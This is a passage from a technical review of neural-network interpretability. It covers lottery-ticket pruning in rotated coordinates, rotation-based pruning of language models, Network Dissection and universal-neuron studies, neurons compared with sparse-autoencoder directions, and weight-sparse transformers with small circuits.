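However, sparse weights don't guarantee monosemantic neurons. A neuron with only two incoming weights is polysemantic if one comes from a cat detector and the other from a car detector. Even a very sparse ticket is therefore only indirect evidence about whether neurons represent single concepts. It could still be good evidence that training favours the standard coordinates of weight space, unless tickets also exist in other coordinate systems.

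### Tickets in randomly rotated coordinates

Alabdulmohsin, Markeeva and colleagues (2021), in *A Generalized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by pruning in other coordinates. They wrote a network's list of weights $w$ as

$$w = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_dv_d,$$

where the $v_i$ are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. In the ordinary coordinates, each direction corresponds to one weight. In randomly rotated coordinates, each direction involves all the weights.

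The pruning procedure is the same, except that it deletes the smallest coefficients $a_i$ instead of the smallest weights. Suppose a network has two weights and the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Deleting the second coefficient keeps both weights but fixes their ratio at 3 to 4. Training then continues with one adjustable number instead of two.

In one experiment, a convolutional network with 28,950 parameters was trained on CIFAR-10 and pruned in randomly rotated coordinates. Pruning still found a solution that was sparse in those coordinates and about as accurate as the full network. It removed none of the network's individual weights, so the ability to prune most coordinates does not depend on the network's own axes.

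The first rounds of pruning may do so little damage because they remove very little of the weight vector's squared length. After a random rotation, the coefficients should look like samples from a Gaussian distribution, for the same reason as in the kurtosis test, so many are close to zero by chance. The smallest 20% account for only about 0.4% of the squared length, and the smallest half for about 7%. Deleting the smallest 80% at once would remove 35%, but iterative pruning retrains the network between rounds, so the remaining coefficients can adjust to compensate.

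The choice of directions still matters. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues mention earlier experiments that fixed random directions before training, rather than selecting them by pruning. Those networks recovered up to 90% of ordinary accuracy with surprisingly few directions, whereas pruning recovered essentially all of it.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conjecture that lottery tickets exist in any coordinate system, and their experiment supports this for one random rotation of a small network. They don't report a run of the same network in its ordinary coordinates, so ordinary coordinates might still allow smaller tickets than random ones do.

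The second experiment did compare two coordinate systems. It used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and pruned only the first layer, which has about 920,000 weights. All 300 neurons had to share one set of input directions, so each deletion removed a direction from the whole layer.

| Input directions | What one deletion removes | Share of the first layer pruned at about 52% accuracy |
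|---|---|---|
| Pixels | One colour value of one pixel | About 95% |
| Discrete cosine transform | One wave pattern across the image | About 98% |

The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. In these coordinates, about 60 of the 3,072 input values were enough to keep the original accuracy, compared with about 150 in the pixel coordinates in which the data arrived. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so one broad pattern can summarise many of them.

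Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the work preliminary. It covers two small networks and one dataset, and 52% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. Still, the random rotation provides a counterexample, and one is enough to undermine the inference that sparsity implies special axes.

### What the pruning rule contributes

A winning ticket proves that a sparse solution exists, but not that training favours sparse solutions, because training produced a dense network whose weights were then set to zero by the pruning rule.

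In the two-unit linear network, the pruning rule can produce alignment that the loss does not favour. Suppose training ends with the hidden layer turned by 30 degrees, so that each unit has one weight of size 0.87 and one of size 0.5. Deleting the smaller half of the encoder's weights leaves each unit with a single input, and retraining brings the loss back to zero with the network perfectly aligned. The same procedure would align the network from almost any other angle, even though the loss is the same at every angle before pruning.

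In the digit experiments, every network that kept at least 5% of its weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the training data did little to favour either dense or sparse solutions. Winning tickets often classified new images slightly better, but the training loss does not measure performance on new images.

Pruning by size also depends on details that don't affect the loss. Rescaling a ReLU neuron so that its incoming weights are larger and its outgoing weights proportionally smaller does not change the loss, but it makes the incoming weights less likely to be pruned and the outgoing ones more likely. Pruning can therefore produce different masks for two networks that compute the same function.

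Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork. This would be an implicit bias towards sparse solutions, but they say they have not tested the conjecture. They did find that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights. Some of this difference arises because the pruning method keeps the weights that end up large.

Tickets are better evidence on the other two claims, at least for sparse weights. They match the performance of the dense networks, so sparse solutions don't have to perform worse. Good tickets also seem to be uncommon among sparse subnetworks, because when Frankle and Carbin chose masks at random, sparser networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Neither finding carries over to monosemantic neurons without further evidence about what the neurons represent.

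### Rotating language models before pruning

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rotated the space of weights, and such a rotation generally doesn't correspond to any symmetry of the network. In a transformer, engineers can instead rotate the residual stream in ways that leave the output unchanged. They look for the rotation that makes the weights easiest to prune. This search would help little if training had already put the weights in the sparsest available form.

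Several methods use this approach. SliceGPT rotates activations to their principal components and deletes the weakest. RotPruner learns a rotation. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls RotPruner's results promising but theoretically unexplained. It also learns rotations, and offers an explanation for why they help.

They start by scoring each weight by how much the output of its layer would change without it:

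$$S_{ij} = W_{ij}^2 \sum_n x_{jn}^2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $x_{jn}$ is the value of input $j$ at token $n$ of some sample text. Rotating the layer's inputs, and its weights to match, leaves the total score unchanged. It can only move importance from some weights to others.

For example, suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.71 and receives uncorrelated inputs of equal strength. Each weight has half of the importance, so deleting either one substantially changes the neuron's output. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are 1 and 0, and deleting the second has no effect. In a real model, the same rotation applies to thousands of neurons, so it cannot concentrate the importance this well for all of them. Gu and colleagues look for the rotation that gives the importance scores the lowest entropy. Entropy falls as importance is concentrated in fewer weights.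 Only the rotation changes during the search, and the model's original weights stay fixed.

They then pruned the rotated models with standard methods. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning with one of these methods, SparseGPT. In the stricter pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, which lets some hardware run the model faster.

| Model | Unpruned | Half deleted | Half deleted after rotation | Two of every four deleted | Two of every four deleted after rotation |
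|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.95 | 6.94 | 6.38 | 9.71 | 7.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 9.57 | 7.60 | 17.67 | 10.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 5.99 | 4.61 | 10.97 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 | 4.94 | 4.78 | 7.19 | 5.85 |

For Llama 3 70B with the stricter pattern, pruning raised perplexity by 8.1 points without rotation and by 3.4 points with it. The models were not retrained after pruning, so retraining cannot explain the gains. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy fell by only 16% over the whole search, and most of the improvement in perplexity came in the first 100 of 2,000 steps.

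Gu and colleagues give each layer its own rotation of the residual stream, so the model needs an extra matrix to convert between neighbouring layers. In Llama 3 8B, these matrices add about 0.5 billion parameters, or 6.7% of the original size. They also reduce the speedup from pruning a layer, from 1.33 times to 1.24 times.

A search that starts from a model's own coordinates will almost always improve on them a little, so the size of the gains is more informative than their existence. Training had left these models in coordinates that were clearly not the sparsest available, as we would expect if rotation did not affect the loss. The improved coordinates are not necessarily more readable, because the score measures how much each weight affects a layer's output and has no term for concepts.

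A ReLU layer does not allow this kind of rotation, as the symmetry argument showed. Ning and Rangaraju (2025) got round this in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* by replacing the activation function in VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. The new function splits a layer's activations into two groups and multiplies each group by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two groups' vectors. Rotating within a group does not change these lengths, so the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. One group would not have been enough, because a layer with a single group gains nothing from having more neurons than its number of inputs plus one.

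This is a useful test because it removes the ReLU's bias toward the neuron axes. Without retraining, Ning and Rangaraju could reliably prune about 30% of the parameters in the network's own coordinates and about 70% after rotating each group to its principal directions. They trained the network with AdamW, which treats coordinates separately, but this evidently did not concentrate importance in a few neurons. The design reduced accuracy by 4.52% compared with a ReLU version, though they did not tune the new activation function or its starting weights.

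### Whether pruning makes neurons easier to read

Even if sparsity does not itself lower the loss, pruning might help interpretability by removing connections that obscure what each neuron does. It could also reduce interpretability by forcing a smaller network to pack more concepts into each neuron. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested both possibilities in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each round, they deleted 20% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their values from early in training.

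After each round, they examined 2,048 units near the network's output. Using a method called Network Dissection, they counted a unit as interpretable if its strongest responses overlapped enough with image regions that people had labelled with a single concept. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy. All three random starts gave this result, and pruning never led to a clear improvement.

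Many units also kept their roles. After Frankle and Bau deleted 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. The units could have changed, since the network retrained almost from the start after each round of deletion.

A sparse network can still have neurons with many inputs, which may be one reason pruning did not help. A neuron that takes a 3 × 3 patch from 512 channels has 4,608 incoming weights. If 16.8% of the network's weights remain and this neuron is pruned at the average rate, it keeps about 770, more than enough to combine unrelated concepts.

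Frankle and Bau studied only one architecture and deleted individual weights, and they note that removing whole units might have quite different effects. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) suggests one difficulty with removing units. Its small networks learned several subtasks, but the skills did not belong to separate groups of neurons, so deleting neurons could not cleanly isolate one subtask. At higher levels of pruning, another 1,000 steps of training on the chosen subtask recovered its performance. This suggests that the retraining, as well as the pruning, created the specialised network.

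Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, report a result that at first seems to contradict Frankle and Bau's. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and deleted 40% of the remaining weights in each of eight rounds, resetting the rest to their original random values. When they examined the reset network before retraining it, they found that the share of interpretable neurons in a late layer rose as pruning progressed.

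Deleting weights can produce such neurons without training the remaining weights. Suppose a first-layer neuron has random weights of 0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and 0.3 for blue. Deleting the last two turns it into a detector for red. Most of the new interpretable neurons did respond to simple things such as colours, and the number that responded to textures fell. Khan and colleagues think that pruning removes connections that harm the network. As evidence, they cite an earlier finding that pruning tends to delete weights that training would have moved towards zero anyway. On this view, the mask stores part of what the network learned.

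The two studies are compatible because they examined networks at different stages. Frankle and Bau measured trained networks, where pruning made no difference until accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues measured untrained networks pruned with a mask taken from trained ones. Their final network kept under 2% of its weights, and its accuracy dropped from 94.32% to 91.18%, so it was not a winning ticket. Any mask leaves neurons with fewer inputs, so random masks of the same density would help separate the effect of choosing the right weights from the effect of having fewer.

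Loss of accuracy is a greater problem in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned networks that classified birds and skin lesions, then fitted a simple model to each network to identify the concepts that mattered most for each class. The concepts changed with pruning. With 23% of the weights left, one of the top three concepts for malignant lesions was a pattern with no clinical relevance to malignancy. But the bird classifier's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of its weights remained. A network this inaccurate would probably rely on different concepts even if something other than pruning had made it inaccurate.

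### Similar accuracy from different codes

In most networks, researchers cannot list the concepts in advance, so they cannot say exactly what a ticket preserves. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) avoided this problem in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* by using a logic task. The task has several clauses, each with four true-or-false inputs. The correct output is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are true.

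Their network first mixes the inputs with a matrix $C_0$, then passes the mixture to a ReLU layer with weights $W_1$. The product

$$C_1 = W_1C_0$$

contains each neuron's effective weights on the original inputs. Bebchuk and Shavit pruned $W_1$ but looked for concepts in $C_1$.

With two inputs, $C_0$ could be the sum-and-difference matrix from the first section. A neuron with the sparse weights (1, 0) in $W_1$ then responds equally to both inputs, while one that responds to $x_1$ alone needs two equal weights. Deleting one weight from $W_1$ therefore changes the neuron's response to both inputs, so making the weights sparser can make the neuron less aligned.

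In $C_1$, the trained neurons used recognisable weight patterns, which Bebchuk and Shavit call codes. A neuron that provides evidence for a clause has positive weights on all four of its inputs. A neuron with a negative effect on the output has one positive weight and three negative ones. The researchers call each combination of a neuron and a clause a location, which lets them check where each code appears.

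In one run, the dense network reached an accuracy of 0.978. The largest 25% of the first layer's weights were then kept and reset to their starting values. The resulting sparse network had an accuracy of 0.856 before retraining, because the mask (the choice of which weights to keep) had created many codes on its own, and 0.963 after retraining. The dense and sparse networks used very different sets of codes.

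They then compared networks with 16 and 32 hidden neurons, averaging the results over several starts and choices of $C_0$. For this comparison, they chose the tickets by estimating how much each weight mattered instead of by its size. In the table, a code is nearly right if at most one of its four signs is wrong.

| Network | First-layer weights | Accuracy | Final codes nearly right before training | Codes of the dense 32-neuron network found at the same location |
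|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 61% | Not applicable |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 55% | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from the original start | 256 | 0.767 | 69% | 53% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from an early point in training | 256 | 0.769 | 79% | 54% |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 59% | All |

Before training, the random mask and the ticket from the original start had the same overall share of nearly right codes, 37%, but the ticket's nearly right codes were more often in locations where the network later used them. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of locations that start close to useful codes. Different masks can preserve the same locations, so a ticket defined this way does not consist of particular weights.

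The retrained tickets nearly matched the dense network's accuracy but recovered only about half of its codes in the same places. Some of the missing codes reappeared for the same clause on a different neuron. The loss on this task evidently allows many arrangements, and even a fixed mask doesn't force the network to return to the arrangement that produced the mask.

These arrangements also do not limit each neuron to one clause. Codes that started out nearly right were more likely to disappear during dense training if their neuron already had many other codes, which suggests that clauses compete for neurons. In the run with the 25% mask, retraining moved one code away from a neuron that would otherwise have held four, but that neuron was still polysemantic, with codes for three clauses.

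Bebchuk and Shavit saw the same general pattern in networks with up to 256 hidden neurons, but they do not expect these exact codes to appear in other architectures.

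## Whether neurons in trained networks are more interpretable than random directions

Researchers who have no complete list of a network's concepts often compare its neurons with random directions in the same layer. A random direction is a sum of all the layer's neurons, with random weights. If training ignored the neuron basis, neurons would be no easier to interpret than random directions, and independently trained networks would agree no more on their neurons than on randomly rotated coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether neurons are interpretable from whether networks agree on them, since a neuron could recur in every network without matching anything a person can name.

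A neuron can easily be more interpretable than a random direction. Suppose a layer represents 256 concepts at right angles to each other. A random direction typically has a weight of only about 0.19 on its strongest concept. A neuron that mixes two concepts equally has a weight of 0.71 on each, so it is much easier to interpret even though it is polysemantic.

### Two early experiments with opposite results

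The first two experiments used image classifiers that are now long outdated, but later studies still build on them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the held-out images that activated a given neuron most strongly. They then chose a random direction $v$ and collected the images $x$ with the largest values of

$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle,$$

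where $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs.

The images in each group had something in common, whether they came from a neuron or a random direction. The digits that most activated one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those with the highest activation along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues, who judged the images by eye and without a score, concluded that the neuron basis was no better than a random one for studying what a layer represents.

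Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement, the same one that Frankle and Bau later applied to pruned networks:

1. Run the network on a collection of images whose regions carry labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and mark the locations above that level.
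3. Compare the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that each concept covers, using the ratio $|M\cap L|\,/\,|M\cup L|$ over the whole collection.
4. Count the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio is above 0.04.
5. Score the layer by the number of different concepts that its units detect.

In an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places, randomly rotating the 256 coordinates of the last convolutional layer reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. Among partial rotations, larger ones left fewer concepts. The neurons were therefore far better aligned with the labelled concepts than random directions were.

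The two studies used different kinds of evidence. A person looking at a group of images can settle on any property they share, while Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept from a fixed list, in the right part of the image. Suppose a layer has separate neurons for beds, lamps and pillows, and a random direction gives all three positive weights. The images that activate this direction most would probably be bedrooms, which look like a coherent group. But the areas of strong activation would be spread over several objects and might not match any of them well.

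The 80% drop may also overstate the loss of interpretable directions, because the score counts each concept once, however many directions detect it. If 100 neurons detected 100 different concepts, and 60 of the rotated directions detected 20 concepts between them, the score would fall by 80%, but the number of detectors would fall by only 40%.

### How much depends on the score

The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000, and the two areas share 200. The shared area divided by the combined area is 200/3,800, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a detector even though 80% of the area it marks lies outside the concept. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

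*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks compared. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the exact threshold of 0.04, although ranking networks is different from comparing neurons with rotated directions.

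The list of concepts also matters, because a unit gets no credit for detecting a concept that isn't on the list. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether a description fitted most of the patches.

| AlexNet layer | Units that people could interpret | Approval of labels written by people | Approval of automatic labels |
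|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were most reliable in the fifth layer, which was used for the rotation test, but even there raters approved them less often than labels written by people. The raters judged only the network's own units, so the experiment did not test whether people would find meaning in rotated directions that the automatic score missed. The experiment is good evidence that neurons align with nameable visual concepts better than random directions do, but the 80% figure applies only to this score.

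### Whether a rotated layer can still do its job

Bau and colleagues point out that rotating a layer's activations removes no information, because an extra matrix can undo the rotation before the activations reach the rest of the network. They conclude that a layer can be just as useful for classification if its units are not interpretable. However, a ReLU network's architecture generally does not include that matrix, so changing the existing weights is not enough to produce the rotated version.

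Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether training could make up for a rotation without the extra matrix. They started with a convolutional network trained with SGD to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the values entering one layer's activation functions, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same for each later layer in turn.

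Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as when they froze the layers at random weights, and it rose more as they rotated more layers. Rotating a single layer also caused substantial damage, especially late in the network.

This experiment supports the symmetry argument that a layer with a pointwise activation function (one that acts on each coordinate separately) cannot use arbitrary coordinates. It provides less evidence about which coordinates training prefers, because the rotated layers were frozen and could not adapt, and another complete training run might reach the same accuracy with quite different neurons.

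### Neurons that recur across training runs

Some neurons from two networks will look similar by chance. Suppose two networks learn the same 1,000-dimensional representation, with activity spread evenly over all directions, but store it in unrelated coordinates. A neuron's best match among the other network's 1,000 neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.11. In real networks, activity is stronger in some directions than in others, so chance matches are closer. Researchers therefore often repeat the matching after a random rotation and compare the results.

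In vision and hearing, neurons do better than random directions. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes defined by individual neurons were consistent between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, between people, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. Nothing about what the axes mean to people was built into the networks, so the agreement must have come from training.

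Few neurons in language models clearly recur across training runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They computed the correlation between every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens and found that 1% to 5% of neurons were *universal*, meaning that counterparts in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs.

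The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families. Some switched off attention heads, some sharpened or flattened the probability distribution over the next token, and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of tokens. Training can evidently produce the same interpretable neuron from different starting weights, but it did so for at most about one neuron in 20. Some of the other neurons may also be interpretable, since networks could divide the same concepts among neurons in different ways.

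*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training and reports that *universal* neurons appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them are still universal at the next stage examined. They also seem to matter for performance, since removing them raises the loss significantly. Those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output.

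Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion for image classifiers. They paired all the neurons in two networks one to one to maximize total covariance. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the average match. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

The different baselines help reconcile these results. A comparison with untrained networks measures whether training makes neurons more alike, while a comparison with rotated coordinates measures whether neurons are more alike than other directions in the same trained networks. Trained neurons can be less alike than untrained ones and still more alike than random directions. An average over all neurons can also hide a small group that recurs. If 5% of pairs had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest 0.2, the average would be only 0.235.

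Chance variation in a network's early layers seems to influence the neurons in its later layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the remaining layers from a new random start, the two networks' neurons matched much better. This result held for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. One solution may therefore have many counterparts with different neurons, even though an arbitrary rotation of any of them would fail.

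### A small advantage in the residual stream

Pointwise activation functions do not act on the residual stream, so we have less reason to expect its coordinates to carry meaning. De Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 language models from six families. Most were transformers, but three were Mamba models, which process text without attention.

One study compared a language model's coordinates with other language models, brain scans of people reading, and linguistic labels and ratings. It matched each unit of these targets with the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. It repeated the test after randomly rotating the model's coordinates. To limit the influence of extreme activations, it left out the first token of each sentence and sometimes the last.

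| Target | Average correlation after rotation | Average correlation in the model's own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain scans, first set of sentences | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain scans, second set of sentences | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The differences are small, but all 12 models averaged higher in their own coordinates on both sets of brain scans. The comparison with other language models was equally consistent. For linguistic properties, the advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate words with the senses.

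De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation, fitting it on training data and testing it on separate data. The fitted rotation gave a higher correlation than the model's own coordinates for every model and target. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks worked about as well as a separate rotation for each task. So there is a coordinate system that separates these linguistic properties better than the one in which the models store their activations.

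Most of the advantage developed during training. In five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, the average advantage of the models' own coordinates over rotated ones was 0.003 at the start, which was not distinguishable from zero. It reached 0.014 by the end of training, and most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

These experiments do not identify the cause, but De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possibility. Neurons write to the residual stream through a weight matrix, and Adam adjusts each entry of that matrix separately. If a residual stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to much the same things as those neurons. Some alignment in the residual stream would then result indirectly from alignment in the layers that feed it.

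### Neurons compared with learned dictionaries

Those layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Many researchers consider MLP neurons too polysemantic to interpret and use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually more of them than the layer has dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of them. Comparing neurons with SAE directions is a harder test than comparing them with random directions, because SAE directions are learned to explain the activations sparsely.

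In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and SAE directions by the size of the circuits built from each. A *circuit* here is a set of units that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The main task was choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and replaced the activation of each of the remaining units with its average.

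Let $m$ be the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing kept and 4.6 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to zero if the circuit contains everything that matters.

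In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. The outputs are the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so the two kinds of circuit describe the same computation just before and just after that multiplication. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons are sparser because they come directly after a pointwise activation function, while the outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP outputs to represent the neuron basis, which made the neuron basis look much worse than it was.

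SAE directions still had a small advantage over neurons when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients. This method estimates a unit's effect by moving its activation in steps from one value to another and averaging the gradients along the way. The advantage disappeared with RelP, which simplifies the model's nonlinear operations and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, counting a neuron separately at each text position. The researchers used the simplification only to rank units and tested the circuits on the original model.

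Further tests linked some neurons to recognisable steps in the model's reasoning. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 questions of this kind, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital by changing a single neuron.

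These findings weaken the case for ignoring neurons, but a circuit can be sparse even if its neurons are not monosemantic. Suppose 200 neurons together determine whether a verb is singular or plural, and each also responds to something unrelated in recipes or computer code. The verb circuit would still have only 200 neurons.

The result also depends on the SAEs used for comparison. Arora and colleagues used existing SAEs with eight times as many directions as the vectors they reconstruct have dimensions, and better SAEs might produce smaller circuits. They argue that neurons have an advantage because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error that researchers cannot interpret. But they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to understand easily, and they chose the 23 neurons in the Dallas example partly because their descriptions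 were clear.

### Loss, architecture or optimiser

Pointwise activation functions seem to partly align features with neurons in the layers that have them. Rotating AlexNet's activations removed most of its detectors, and Llama's neurons gave much smaller circuits than the coordinates after the next weight matrix. The residual stream has no pointwise activation function, and its coordinates have only a slight advantage over random directions. This contrast is only suggestive, because the studies used different networks, tasks and scores.

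Examining a trained network also does not show why training favoured its neurons, because two different causes could produce exactly the same final weights. Aligned solutions might have had a lower loss than entangled ones. Or the losses might have been equal, and ReLU neurons might have specialised because each learns only from the inputs that activate it, as in the experiments of Alleman and colleagues.

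Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test the first explanation directly in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, adding a term that pulled one layer's axes either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pulled towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They interpret this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance in networks with nonlinear activation functions.

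However, their measure of alignment depends on a layer's overall representation as well as its individual neurons. Pulling a network towards a successful reference could therefore help it represent useful information, while pushing it away could hinder this. Training another set of networks that are pulled towards a rotated copy of the reference would help separate these effects from the effect of the axes.

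*Contravariance Theory* attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. As de Varda and colleagues explain, the theory predicts agreement between individual units only when a pointwise nonlinearity acts on them, so it does not account for the small advantage in the residual stream. The Adam optimizer might explain that advantage, but it cannot explain why rotating the CIFAR-10 network's layers did so much damage, because Brown and colleagues trained that network with SGD.

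Khosla and colleagues found that privileged axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to read from them. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found that a linear readout of linguistic properties concentrates its weight on fewer units in the model's own coordinates than after a random rotation. An ordinary loss does not reward either kind of efficiency, so these benefits cannot by themselves explain why training would produce aligned neurons.

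Researchers could isolate the architecture's effect by applying the activation function in rotated coordinates. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that the directions singled out by the activation function predict alignment better than the neuron axes, and it provides a tool for measuring whether activations cluster around those directions. If interpretable directions moved with the activation function under both SGD and Adam, the optimiser's coordinates could not be the main cause. Researchers would still need to compare the losses of aligned and entangled solutions to learn whether the activation function makes aligned solutions better or only easier for training to reach.

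## Training with an added preference for readable weights, and what it costs

Developers can compare the losses of readable and entangled solutions by training one network with a penalty or constraint that rewards a property such as sparse weights, and another of the same size without it. If both networks reach the same loss, readable solutions have no disadvantage in loss for that task and size. If the unconstrained network still comes out entangled, entanglement had no disadvantage in loss either. The toy networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained came close to this case.

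If the constrained network has a higher loss, training on the task alone favours solutions that the constraint rules out. This conclusion holds only for the training method and network size tested. A better method might find a readable solution that this one missed, and a larger network might have room for one. The constraint may also exclude some readable solutions, because sparsity is only a proxy for readability.

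An experiment that holds the network's size fixed measures how much the readability constraint raises the loss. If the experiment holds the loss fixed instead, the constrained network is usually larger, and the comparison measures how much more readable the weights can be with the extra size.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost all weights are zero. Researchers usually prune a network after training it, but here the constraint applies throughout training:

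1. Compute an ordinary AdamW update for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest entries and set all the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.
3. Repeat, gradually lowering this fraction during the first half of training until it reaches its target.

A weight at zero can become non-zero again if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. The network can therefore change its connections as it learns, whereas a lottery ticket has a fixed mask. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero. A milder constraint on the activations allows about a quarter of them to be non-zero at each point where it applies.

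This constraint prevents the residual stream from being rotated freely, because a rotation would make nearly all the weights that read from or write to the stream non-zero. Each neuron can connect to only a few residual coordinates, which discourages spreading a concept over many of them.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to remember whether a variable held a set or a string.

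For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They trained a mask to select a small set of units that kept the task loss low, and froze the rest at their average activations. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They measured a circuit's size by the number of non-zero weights connecting its units.

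Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Freezing only the units in a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the rest of the model could not easily replace them.

The circuit for closing strings has only 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to trace them even without knowing the task.

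Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding tokens. If each bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

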